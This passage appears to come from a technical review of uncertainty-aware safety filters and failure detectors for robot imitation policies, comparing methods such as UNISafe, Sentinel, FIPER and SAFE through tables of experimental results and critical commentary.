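The first of three tasks used a simulated car that drives at a constant speed and can only steer. Its 1,000 training trajectories never entered the forbidden zone, so the filter had no example of a failure. Seo and colleagues could calculate which states were truly safe, and they compared several measures of uncertainty, each with its own calibrated threshold:

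| Measure of uncertainty | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states refused | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble divergence | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| Variance of the networks' means | 88% | 97% | 94% |
| Largest predicted noise, as in MOPO | 78% | 88% | 79% |
| Rarity of the state and action | 98% | 87% | 77% |
| Rarity of the state alone | 99% | 56% | 64% |

The method that considered only the state missed 44% of the unsafe states, which fits the explanation that invented states look familiar. Simple variance did almost as well as the divergence. The threshold ε mattered more than which of the two was used. With ε raised by 0.3, the divergence detected only 43% of the unsafe states.

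This comes close to a test of a novel hazard. But as with Menda and colleagues' pendulum, the demonstrations had avoided danger, so unfamiliar states were likely to be dangerous.

In a second version, the car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the data included 50 trajectories of random driving, some of which hit it. A latent safety filter without uncertainty accepted 30% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, the car avoided the obstacle 63% of the time with the plain filter and 82% of the time with UNISafe. Across all of the roughly 10,000 starting positions, the two did about equally well (98% and 97%).

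UNISafe's advantage depended on how little the data showed of the danger. Seo and colleagues varied the amount of random driving and measured the average of the two accuracies, for safe and for unsafe states:

| Random trajectories | Plain filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 50 | 84% | 93% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |

The car could also leave the mapped area while avoiding the obstacle. The space outside was safe but entirely unfamiliar, so the researchers used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there. The results therefore exclude a kind of false alarm that a real robot would have to handle.

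### Pulling blocks out of stacks and towers

In the second task, a simulated arm had to pull out the middle one of three stacked blocks without dropping the top one. The policy was trained with reinforcement learning, and the filters learned from 3,000 of its trajectories, some safe and some unsafe. The table gives results over 1,000 starting positions. CQL and COMBO are offline reinforcement learning methods that lower the values of unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty.

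| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| CQL | 63% | 33% | 4% |
| COMBO | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| Uncertainty only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Plain latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe with variance of means | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| UNISafe with largest predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| UNISafe with rarity | 66% | 24% | 10% |
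| UNISafe with ensemble divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% |

UNISafe halved the failures, but a fifth of the runs still failed. The version with simple variance had a slightly lower failure rate, although Seo and colleagues write that UNISafe had the lowest. The simple-variance version left far more runs unfinished, so the divergence mostly helps by reducing unnecessary caution. Even so, UNISafe replaced 38% of the policy's actions, compared with 7% for the plain filter.

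Seo and colleagues used the same task to test a penalty like the one in MOPO. They trained a policy offline with the ensemble divergence as u and λ = 0.5. It failed in 63% of the runs, and in 95% when the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. When they added UNISafe to this policy, the rates fell to 26% and 36%. They conclude that a soft penalty in training isn't enough for safety. The result is strong evidence against relying on this policy. But they report only one value of λ, and a stronger penalty might have done better.

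In the third task, a real robot arm had to pull a block out of a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data consisted of 480 successful attempts, 90 collapses and 150 random movements without contact. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and gave the plain filter a stricter override threshold to make the comparison fair. The tower collapsed in 82% of the replays with the plain filter and 8% with UNISafe.

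This is UNISafe's most impressive result, and it comes from real hardware. But a replay can't show whether the robot would have finished its task, and the blocks always started in the same arrangement. The tower can fall in many ways that the 90 recorded collapses don't include, so these were new failures of familiar objects. None of the three tasks tested how well the robot steers around a new object, and the method assumes that no unknown disturbances occur during operation.

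### When the networks agree on a wrong prediction

Cao and Bansal found a simple case in which UNISafe fails. They trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's uncertainty hardly changed in the zone and stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The positions and steering commands were familiar, so the networks all predicted the old speed. Ensemble disagreement has the same weakness when used to detect a faulty engine on Mittag and colleagues' spacecraft.

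Their own filter uses the world model's latest errors. At each step, it compares the latent state that the model predicted with the one that the encoder infers from the new image. It then takes the lowest safety value among all latent states within a certain radius of the next prediction. Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.5 and the override threshold is 0.15. With a small radius, the lowest value might be 0.4, so the action goes ahead. With a large radius, it might be 0.05, so the safety policy takes over.

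*Adaptive conformal inference* sets the radius. The filter starts with the largest permitted radius. Once it has recorded some errors, it aims for a radius that 20% of them exceed. Each error above the radius lowers this share by 4 percentage points, which makes the radius larger, and each error below it raises the share by 1 point. Five errors in a row above the radius bring the share from 20% to zero and return the radius to its maximum. The share stays steady when one error exceeds the radius for every four that fall below it.

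This bound holds even if the environment changes, but it covers prediction errors, not accidents. It is also loose over short periods. With the settings from the simulated arm experiment, Cao and Bansal's theorem guarantees with 95% probability that at most 47% of the errors in a 100-step run exceed the radius.

In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose at once, and the car turned away in time. An earlier adaptive filter, ACoFi, didn't respond. It adjusts the override threshold when the safety value differs from its training target, but both numbers come from the same wrong world model, so they remained consistent.

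Cao and Bansal also tested the filters on an imitation policy controlling a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When they disturbed the world model's timing or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but left many runs unfinished, because it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. It was too cautious in this test, although it had been too lax with the slippery car. The adaptive filter had the most successes and far fewer failures than the plain filter or ACoFi.

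They replayed recorded actions on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Some of the recorded attempts had missed the bin. UNISafe and the adaptive filter both prevented many failures when the arm jerked the tomato out, probably because the movement was unfamiliar. When images were delayed, the ensemble's uncertainty stayed low, and the best of the other filters rescued only half as many failed attempts as the adaptive one. Delayed observations had also been hard to detect on Mittag and colleagues' spacecraft.

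The adaptive filter can respond only after a prediction goes wrong. This works on a slippery floor, where the first few errors are harmless and indicate what will come next. The filter would help less with an obstacle that behaves as predicted until the robot touches it.

### What the latent state leaves out

All of these filters rely only on the latent state. If the encoder maps a safe situation and a dangerous one to the same latent state, a filter that blocks the dangerous one must also block the safe one. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how cautious this makes a filter in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*.

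They group recorded steps with similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe steps that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe step. For example, take 100 safe steps in three cells:

| Cell | Safe steps | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 9 |

A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse cells B and C to block every unsafe step. This means also refusing 40 of the 100 safe steps, so the overlap is 40%. Mootz and colleagues prove that no filter of this kind can block every unsafe step while refusing fewer safe ones. A filter that uses the exact latent state can, unless the codes are practically identical.

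They tested this with a simulated ball in a maze, where a block appeared in a different place in each run and was visible in the camera images. They compared three encoders: the world model's own, trained without safety labels; one trained for both prediction and safety; and a separate one trained on safety labels alone.

Mootz and colleagues also used conformal prediction, but calibrated it on held-out unsafe actions instead of familiar trajectories. Their threshold therefore puts a 2% bound on the share of unsafe actions that the filter accepts, but it doesn't limit the share of false alarms.

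| | World model's encoder | Trained for both | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, all kinds | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, because of the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but it hit a wall or the block in almost half of all runs. The separate encoder prevented most of these collisions without reducing the number of goals reached.

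The world model's encoder kept almost no information about the block in its code. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the filter never distinguished the safe scene from the dangerous one. Its overall error rate still stayed within the 2% limit because most unsafe actions involved walls. A system can therefore meet a limit set across all known hazards while having a high error rate for one of them.

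The experiment didn't include uncertainty estimates, but an ensemble that receives only this code would hardly react to the block either. The separate safety encoder may not solve this, since its training rewards it only for keeping details that predicted past failures. It keeps information about blocks because they were in its training data, but it might discard information about a new object, such as a pallet. The study covers one maze and one world model, and the size of the overlap depends on the number of cells, though the separate encoder had the lowest overlap at every setting.

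### Guarding an imitation policy

A filter needs only the action that a policy proposes, so it can guard a cloned policy without retraining it. Nakamura and colleagues used the same filter for a person steering the arm and for two imitation policies. One policy had learned from unsafe demonstrations of lifting the Skittles bag, which was sealed during recording so that nothing fell out. With an open bag, it spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle. The other policy had learned from careful demonstrations and spilled one Skittle in 15 runs, with or without the filter, so the filter didn't make it spill more.

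Seo and colleagues guarded an imitation policy in the stacked-block task. It had learned from 200 safe trajectories.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Failure with varied blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 44% | 4% | 58% |
| Uncertainty only, trained on successes | 50% | 38% | 12% | 53% |
| Plain latent safety filter | 42% | 51% | 7% | 62% |
| UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% | 31% |

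UNISafe reduced failures by about two thirds with the usual blocks and by almost half with the varied ones. The plain filter made the policy slightly worse, which shows that an override can do harm if the world model's predictions are wrong.

UNISafe also left 28% of the runs unfinished, compared with 8% for the policy from reinforcement learning. Cao and Bansal also saw unfinished runs with their own filter. They explain that an imitation policy has to resume its task after an intervention, which it wasn't trained to do. The filter prevents the accident but may leave the robot in a state that no demonstration covers. An unfinished run is usually better than an accident, but finishing the task still takes a person or a better policy.

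The filter's main drawback is the data it needs. The imitation policy in the block task needed 200 safe trajectories, while the filter learned from 3,000 safe and unsafe ones with a failure label at every step. For the Skittles bag, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,000 trajectories of random movement, 150 safe lifts and 150 spills, and labelled the visible failures by hand. Collecting data through random movements and deliberate failures would not be acceptable with a car in traffic.

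The filter trained on 1,500 successful trajectories and no failures treats everything unfamiliar as a failure. It lowered the imitation policy's failure rate only from 44% to 38%, so in this task uncertainty was much more useful when combined with labelled failures than when used instead of them.

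## 2023–2026: Failure detection for imitation policies that generate action sequences

Most recent work on imitation learning tries to detect failures, which is simpler than building a latent safety filter. A detector monitors the policy during a run and raises an alarm when the robot seems to be failing at its task.

In this work, a *failure* is a run in which the robot doesn't complete its task, which is different from running into a hazard. A robot that leaves a towel half folded has failed without harming anything, while one that knocks over a glass but finishes its task may count as successful. A high failure detection rate is therefore only indirect evidence about safety.

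### Several right answers to one observation

The new detectors are mostly a response to new kinds of policy. A *diffusion policy* starts with random numbers and removes noise from them step by step until they form a plan, a short sequence of actions. A *flow policy* also turns random numbers into a plan, but it does so by following a learned velocity. *Vision-language-action models* (VLAs) are larger networks that follow written instructions and build on models pretrained on images and text. The robot usually carries out the first few actions of a plan and then generates a new one.

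Diffusion and flow policies start from random numbers, so they can produce many different plans from the same observation. This is useful when people have demonstrated a task in several ways, but it undermines the doubt rule of EnsembleDAgger, which treats spread in the ensemble's actions as a sign of missing data. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) gives the example of a robot that can go around a circle clockwise or anticlockwise. The policies in an ensemble disagree where the two paths split, even though the demonstrations cover that place well.

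This causes silent failures as well as false alarms. Lee, Kang and Kuo trained policies to push a T-shaped block to a target in simulation. In one version, a single expert gave the demonstrations, and in the other, two experts turned the block in opposite directions. The table compares an ensemble of five diffusion policies with their own method, Diff-DAgger, over 100 runs per version:

| Demonstrations | Ensemble: failures detected | Ensemble: false alarms | Diff-DAgger: failures detected | Diff-DAgger: false alarms |
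|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 100% | 89% | 83% | 8% |
| Two experts | 29% | 10% | 100% | 48% |

In this section, "false alarms" means the share of successful runs in which the detector raised an alarm. With two experts, the ensemble missed most of the failures, probably because the alarm threshold comes from the variance on the training data. If the policies already disagree there because both directions are valid, the threshold ends up too high for unfamiliar states to exceed. The alarm settings also differed between the two versions, so the second expert may not explain the whole change.

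Ensembles of these policies are also slow to train and run. On the pushing task, the five-policy ensemble took about five times as long to train as a single policy and nearly four times as long to run. Drawing several plans from one large model also adds time. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) found that generating ten plans instead of one made two VLAs 1.5 and 2.2 times slower.

### Signals from the plans themselves

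Diff-DAgger needs only one policy and one plan, and uses the policy's own training loss as the measure of uncertainty:

1. The policy generates a plan for the current observation.
2. The program makes several hundred copies of the plan and adds a different amount of random noise to each.
3. The policy's network tries to undo the noise, as it did in training. Its average squared error is the uncertainty.

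The network was trained on noisy versions of the expert's plans, so its error should be small for similar plans in similar situations. Where the paths split, the error should be small for both directions. The robot calls the expert if the error exceeds a high percentile of the errors on the training data. In most tasks, the error must exceed this threshold for two decisions in a row.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces *STAC* (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), a detector that instead checks whether successive plans are consistent. Suppose a robot plans 16 actions, carries out eight and plans again. The last eight actions of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same moments. STAC samples many plans each time and measures the statistical distance between the old and new groups over this overlap.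 The distance is close to zero if, in each group, half of the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. It is large if most of the old plans go left and most of the new ones go right. STAC adds up the distances over the run and raises an alarm when the total is too high.

A robot can also be consistently wrong, for instance if it stalls or confidently puts an object in the wrong place. Agia and colleagues therefore combine STAC with a second check in a system called *Sentinel*. The second check uses a general vision-language model, such as GPT-4o, to assess whether the robot is making progress, based on a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable when a robot has stalled but too slow to prevent an imminent collision.

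*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) reports that STAC typically gives high uncertainty when a robot chooses between valid plans. For example, while the robot is still far from an obstacle, half of its plans may go left and half right. Once it starts to turn left, nearly all of them go left. The distribution of plans has changed a lot, although nothing is wrong.

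Their alternative is to measure the *entropy* of the plans, which depends on how many different options the plans are scattered over but not on how far apart the options are. The program divides the range of possible positions into bins and checks how evenly the sampled plans fill them. Here is a made-up example with ten sampled steering values and bins 0.2 wide:

| Situation | Sampled values | Variance | Entropy |
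|---|---|---|---|
| Two clear options | Five at −1, five at 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| No clear option | Two each at −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.08 | 1.61 |

The variance is more than twelve times as high in the first situation, where the policy has two good options, as in the second, where it doesn't clearly favor any option. The entropy is higher in the second. But entropy will still be low if the policy consistently generates similar wrong plans, because they all fall into the same few bins.

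### Signals from the observations

A detector can also ignore the plans and test whether the robot's observations look like those from successful runs. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared several such tests in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* They argue that robots can fail in too many ways to collect examples of them all. For example, a single policy that had to put a square on a peg dropped it early or late, failed to pick it up, or left it on the peg at various angles.

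Their best score, *logpZO*, uses a flow network that learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise. The network outputs a list of numbers, which are moderate for a familiar observation but tend to include extreme values for an unfamiliar one. The score is the sum of the squared numbers, so it tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations.

Another option, *random network distillation*, uses two networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second is trained to reproduce the first one's output on familiar data. The second hasn't been trained on unfamiliar inputs, so the two networks' outputs usually differ more on them. The idea resembles the randomised prior functions of Osband and colleagues, but it doesn't need an ensemble.

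Xu and colleagues vary the threshold during a run, because a gripper may normally score higher when closing on an object than when moving through empty space. They set the threshold using conformal prediction on successful runs. As with UNISafe, this limits false alarms but not missed failures.

Römer and colleagues' detector, *FIPER*, combines both kinds of signal. It computes one score by applying random network distillation to the policy's own image features and another from the entropy of the policy's plans. It sums each score over a short window of recent decisions and raises an alarm only if both sums are too high. An unfamiliar tablecloth therefore doesn't cause an alarm as long as the entropy of the plans stays low.

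### How many failures they detect

Most of the tests use a changed version of the task to make the policy fail more often. The table gives results for three detectors that learn from successful runs or demonstrations only:

| Detector | Task | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger | Stacking cubes, simulated | 88% | 23% | not given |
| | Plugging in a charger, simulated | 68% | 18% | not given |
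| Sentinel | Closing a box of unusual size, two simulated robots | 100% | 10% | 14.3 s |
| | Pushing a chair, real mobile robot | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |
| FIPER | Average of five tasks, two of them on real robots | 91% | 35% | 30% of the longest run |

Sentinel's results look the best, but the test with the real chair included only ten successful and ten failed runs. STAC alone detected eight of the failures, and the vision-language model detected nine. STAC's threshold was also calibrated on only ten successful runs. Even if it had been set at the highest total among those ten, a new successful run would have had a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it.

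The two parts of Sentinel seem to complement each other. In a simulated test where the failures were mostly stalls and consistent mistakes, STAC alone detected 44% of the failures, while the full Sentinel system detected 93%, with a false alarm rate only seven percentage points higher.

The results for STAC depend a lot on how it is used. On the task of pushing a T-shaped block, Agia and colleagues report a *balanced accuracy* (the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm) of over 90%. Römer and colleagues tested STAC on data from the same study and got 71%, the same as for FIPER. They summed STAC's score over a window of recent decisions instead of the whole run, and averaged the results over several thresholds.

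Adding up a detector's scores over the whole run can make the detector look better than it is. If each new plan adds 1 to the total and successful runs take about 20 plans, their totals are about 20 and the threshold might be 22. A failing robot keeps trying until the time limit, after 40 plans, so it crosses the threshold at the 23rd plan even if its plans are as consistent as those in a successful run. Römer and colleagues conclude that detectors using running totals identify failed runs mainly by their length, which raises accuracy but delays the alarm.

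FIPER's results involve a similar choice. Römer and colleagues tried several thresholds, and also a version that raises an alarm if either score is too high:

| Alarm if | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Percentile at each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% of the longest run |
| Both scores are high | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
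| Either score is high | Conformal constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score is high | Percentile at each moment | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The first row is the version that performs best by the paper's main measure, but the guarantee on false alarms doesn't apply to its threshold. The guarantee does apply to the conformal band, which was set to allow false alarms in 1% to 10% of successful runs but produced them in 16%. It covers only familiar conditions, while the tests also included successful runs under changed ones. The thresholds were also calibrated on the same runs used to train the novelty score, which strictly speaking breaks the guarantee.

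Requiring both signals seems risky for novel hazards. If a pallet lies on a route that the policy always drives straight along, the image will be unfamiliar, but the policy may still generate the same plan every time. Its entropy would then stay low, and FIPER would give no warning. Römer and colleagues suggest using the version that warns on either signal where a failure could endanger people. That version would probably also work better for the pallet, but it interrupts more than half of the successful runs.

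### How early the alarm comes

The times in these tables are measured from the start of the run, so they don't show how much warning the robot would have had. An alarm at 9.6 seconds might come before the chair gets stuck or well after. Agia and colleagues say that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and doesn't try to predict them.

Lee, Kang and Kuo describe separate runs with three methods. With Diff-DAgger, the robot called the expert at 9.1 seconds, after a charger began to slip from its gripper, and the expert had time to finish the task. With ThriftyDAgger, the robot called at 14.7 seconds, after dropping the charger. With the ensemble, it never called, and the run timed out at 25 seconds. These runs were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often a call comes in time.

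Gu and colleagues measured timing more directly by having people mark the moment in each failed run when the failure happened or somebody should have stepped in. They report that their detector could reach high accuracy early in a run, potentially before the marked moment. But in their two examples of failures on a real robot, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper.

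### Learning from failed runs

SAFE, a failure detector built by Gu and colleagues, learns from failures as well as successes. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) can attempt tasks they weren't trained on, so calibrating a new detector for each task isn't practical. SAFE is instead one small network trained on many tasks. It takes the VLA's internal features just before they become actions and outputs a failure score. In one example, these features moved into the same region whenever the VLA was failing, even on different tasks.

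Each run in the training data needs only one label, success or failure. Training raises the failure score at every step of a failed run, including early steps where nothing has gone wrong. The network may therefore learn to recognise difficult situations before a failure occurs. It may also learn which tasks often fail, although this is less likely with the real-robot data, which has 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks.

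Gu and colleagues tested three VLAs on simulated tasks and held some of the tasks out of the detector's training. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over four combinations of model and benchmark:

| Detector | Tasks in its training data | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simple network | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| SAFE, network with memory | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Distance to stored features | 0.81 | 0.74 |
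| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Variance of ten sampled plans | 0.71 | 0.71 |

SAFE did slightly better than the other methods on held-out tasks. The method in the third row compares the current features with stored ones from successful and failed runs, and it did nearly as well without training a network. The VLA's features therefore already seem to contain much of the information about failure. Gu and colleagues also gave logpZO failed runs for this comparison, so its result doesn't measure how well it detects failures without failure data.

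The last row qualifies the argument against variance. Its AUROC of 0.71 is well above chance, so the spread among sampled plans contains some information about failure, at least for these models and tasks. The main objection to using variance for VLAs may be the time sampling takes, whereas SAFE adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

### Unfamiliar objects and scenes

A held-out task isn't necessarily dangerous or even very strange, and most of the other tests change only the size, shape or position of familiar objects. Such changes are enough to reveal false alarms. In the box-closing test, the policy succeeded in 41% of the runs with unusual boxes. Three detectors that compared images with those from earlier successful runs raised an alarm in all of these successes, so a robot that stopped at each alarm would have completed none of them. STAC, with its most accurate distance measure,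 raised an alarm in only 7% of the successes.

Xu and colleagues tested their method on real robots in conditions that differed from training. One robot had learned to fold a red towel that lay flat, but was tested with the towel crumpled and a blue spatula next to it. Another had learned to wipe up spills with white and grey towels and had to use a green one. In a third test, a person pulled the towel away while the robot was folding it. The robots could still succeed in these conditions, but usually failed in the crumpled-towel test. Across simulated and real tasks, the researchers found that their method detected failures faster and more accurately than STAC.

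The spatula was absent from the training data, but it isn't a hazard. The towel was also crumpled, so a correct alarm doesn't show whether the detector responded to the spatula. An alarm counts as correct whenever the run fails, so a detector can do well in such a test without indicating where the problem is.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE under larger changes, including new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and reworded instructions. Their own method adds runs with such changes to the data used to train the detector and set its threshold. They repeat a run with, for example, extra objects on the table or a paraphrased instruction, and record whether the robot succeeds.

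They measured performance by the *F1 score*, which is high only if a detector finds most failures and most of its alarms are correct. The scores are averages over nine threshold settings, from strict to lax:

| Detector | π₀, real robot | π₀-FAST, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm in every run | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The extra data helped with both VLAs, but for π₀ (a flow-based VLA) a detector that always raises an alarm did better than either method. This is partly due to the measure. Constant alarms scored an F1 of 0.73, which implies that about 58% of the runs failed, so most of those alarms were correct. The average also includes strict settings at which a detector raises few alarms. Even so, 0.54 is a poor score for a system meant to work under changed conditions.

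Their AUROC figures also rose, from 0.26 to 0.38 for π₀ and from 0.55 to 0.67 for π₀-FAST. These figures come from only the nine settings, so they aren't comparable with those from Gu and colleagues. With this method, a detector that always raises an alarm scores 0 instead of the usual 0.5.

SAFECAST prepares a detector for changes that its developers thought of. Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that performance may still degrade under other changes. For π₀ on the real robot, only two of the extra training runs involved new objects or tasks, so the result is weak evidence about whether a detector can learn to handle new objects in general.

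### After the alarm

An alarm stops the robot in Sentinel, while in Diff-DAgger it makes the expert take over and finish the task. The policy later trains on the expert's actions. With the same number of demonstrations, a real arm trained this way succeeded in 80% of attempts at stacking and 95% of attempts at loading bread into a toaster, compared with 60% and 80% for ordinary behavior cloning. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the gains are uncertain. Gu and colleagues suggest that the robot stop, backtrack or ask for help, while Rajaprakash and colleagues leave human intervention to future work.

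The tests of detection accuracy can't show that an alarm prevented a failure. To judge whether an alarm was correct, researchers have to know how the run would have ended without it, so they let the policy continue or use recorded runs. Testing prevention would take a separate experiment that compares outcomes with and without a response, as Seo and colleagues did when they used UNISafe to safeguard an imitation policy.

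Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, did test a response that needs no person. Their system corrects the actions of a flow policy on a real robot arm. It first rates each state and action by whether the target object is visible, whether the scene looks like the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp the object. A small network combines these into one number, h, which is positive if the task still seems achievable. The system then learns a longer-term score:

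Q(s, a) = min{h(s, a), γ · Q(s′, a′)}

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and γ is a discount factor close to 1. Like the safety value of the latent filters, Q can fall before anything visibly goes wrong, but it is computed from the action the policy would take next rather than the best available action.

When Q gets close to zero, the system changes the proposed action in the direction that raises Q fastest. Learning Q requires examples of failure, which Ahmed and Begum collected in a visual copy of the workspace built from 100 photographs. They disturbed the policy there in about 500 runs per task, and about 40% of those runs failed. They report that, in two tasks on the real arm, policies that failed when disturbed succeeded consistently with the corrections.

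This is evidence that an imitation policy can recover from a predicted failure without an expert. But the system's assurance applies only if objects are within 5 cm and 30 degrees of their usual positions, and the failures it avoids are mostly failed grasps. None of the three ratings measures whether the arm will hit something else. An unfamiliar obstacle might lower the rating for how familiar the scene looks, but the training method also makes Q highest for demonstrated actions. If the obstacle were somewhere the expert used to move, the correction could push the arm towards it.

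## Why avoiding novel hazards has been studied less in imitation learning

Imitation learning researchers have studied uncertainty a great deal, mostly to decide when a robot should stop or call an expert. They have rarely used it to steer a robot around a kind of danger missing from its training data. The closest attempts are partial. RIP chose cautious routes on new roads but met mostly familiar obstacles, Henaff and colleagues penalised uncertainty only during training, and UNISafe used labelled failures to help protect a cloned policy.

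### What the surveys cover

Recent surveys show a similar imbalance. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reviews robots that learn tasks such as inserting pegs and grinding surfaces. It covers uncertainty-aware models as a safety technique but excludes imitation learning, on the grounds that it mainly aims to replicate behaviour, not to manage safety. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) sorts imitation methods by the expert data they use and how they are trained. It has no separate category for uncertainty, and it calls safety "critical but often overlooked". Safe RL, by contrast, has been surveyed so often that *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) includes a table comparing itself with earlier surveys.

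None of these surveys counts papers on novel hazards, so they are only indirect evidence. Some imitation learning work does address safety. For example, *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) combines safety requirements with robustness to changes in the data. There is also less RL work on novel hazards than the number of surveys suggests, since much of safe RL concerns known constraints. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) argues that robot learning in general has methods for estimating uncertainty, but that researchers still have to connect them to the choice of actions.

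Part of the gap may come from how research is classified. An imitation learning project that adds recorded failures, a cost function and a model of outcomes to its demonstrations could equally be classified as offline RL or as work on safety filters.

### The nearest thing to a comparison

No published study seems to have trained the same robot once with RL and once with imitation learning, given both versions an uncertainty estimate and tested them on the same novel hazard. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In that study, a wheeled robot had to cross cluttered rooms using a laser scanner. The data came from a policy trained earlier with RL, with 90% from successful runs and 10% from runs that ended in a collision.

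Their method learns the value of each action from both kinds of run, but the policy copies actions only from the successful ones, with more weight on those of higher value. They compared it with cloning and two simpler versions of offline RL:

| Method | Data | Collisions, hardest room | Collisions, all three rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Successes | 30.7% | 13.1% |
| Offline RL | Successes | 27.4% | 12.3% |
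| Offline RL | Both, simply mixed | 32.4% | 14.8% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | Both, kept separate | 25.3% | 10.9% |

The gain over cloning is small and could easily be due to chance, since 30.7% and 25.3% correspond to 46 and 38 collisions in 150 runs (50 tasks repeated three times). In the hardest room, offline RL without collision data achieved more than half of the improvement. Simply mixing the collisions into the training data made the robot perform worse than cloning did, so having failure data isn't enough if the policy also learns to copy it.

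The study doesn't settle the question about novel hazards, because none of the methods estimated uncertainty and the simulated rooms mostly contained ordinary obstacles in new arrangements. In one real-world test, the robot avoided a pedestrian who appeared suddenly, but Wang and colleagues report this only for their own method.

### What each kind of training supplies

The two settings usually give a robot different material to work with:

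| | RL with recorded collisions | Plain imitation from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes in the data | Collisions and safe runs | Mostly successes |
| Actions near an obstacle | Good and bad ones | The expert's choice |
| Cost of a collision | Set by the engineer | None |
| What an ensemble can disagree about | The result of an action | The expert's next action |
| Person to ask | Not always | Usually, at least during training |

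The most obvious difference from reinforcement learning is that imitation learning data lacks failures. A collision predictor trained without them can learn to expect no collisions anywhere. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) note that research groups mostly collect and release expert data with successful outcomes. Deliberately recording dangerous situations could supply the missing examples but also endanger people and robots, and they say few researchers have examined this trade-off.

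But *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) points out that failures are unavoidable when people collect data by hand, so real datasets often contain some already. It proposes selecting the failures that best complement the successes, because adding failures indiscriminately can destabilise training. Simulators can also supply failures. *ProWorld* (2026), a world model for evaluating robot policies, learns partly from simulated failures by predicting what happens after each failed action.

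An imitation learning project could therefore obtain enough examples of failure to train a collision predictor. Like the failures an RL robot experiences in training, these examples would not include the novel hazard.

### Disagreement about actions and uncertainty about outcomes

Cloned policies don't predict outcomes, so an ensemble of them can measure only whether its members would choose the same action. DRIL's reward, for instance, doesn't depend on whether an action leads to a crash.

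Lütjens and colleagues considered a similar shortcut for RL, taking the uncertainty from the policy's own output. They rejected it because the estimate would mix uncertainty about several objectives and wouldn't focus on the region where a collision might happen. The objection also applies to cloned policies, which might disagree about speed or about which side to pass on when every option is safe.

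*Conformalized Teleoperation* (2024) shows that this kind of uncertainty can be a poor measure of danger. A person guided a robot arm to an object in 60 demonstrations, taking varied paths through open space and moving precisely near the object. The model's uncertainty about the arm's actions reflected this variation, so it was high in open space and lowest next to the object, where a small error usually matters more.

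*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) reports that ensembles of policies also gave many false alarms when a gripper was grasping or releasing something. Predicting outcomes can lead to errors too. In the same study, ThriftyDAgger's learned estimate of success tended to rise as the robot made progress, so a fixed threshold caused false alarms early in a task and missed failures towards the end.

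Uncertainty measures designed for generative policies avoid some false alarms because they allow for several correct actions. They still don't predict what will happen if the robot carries out its plan.

### A corridor and a fork

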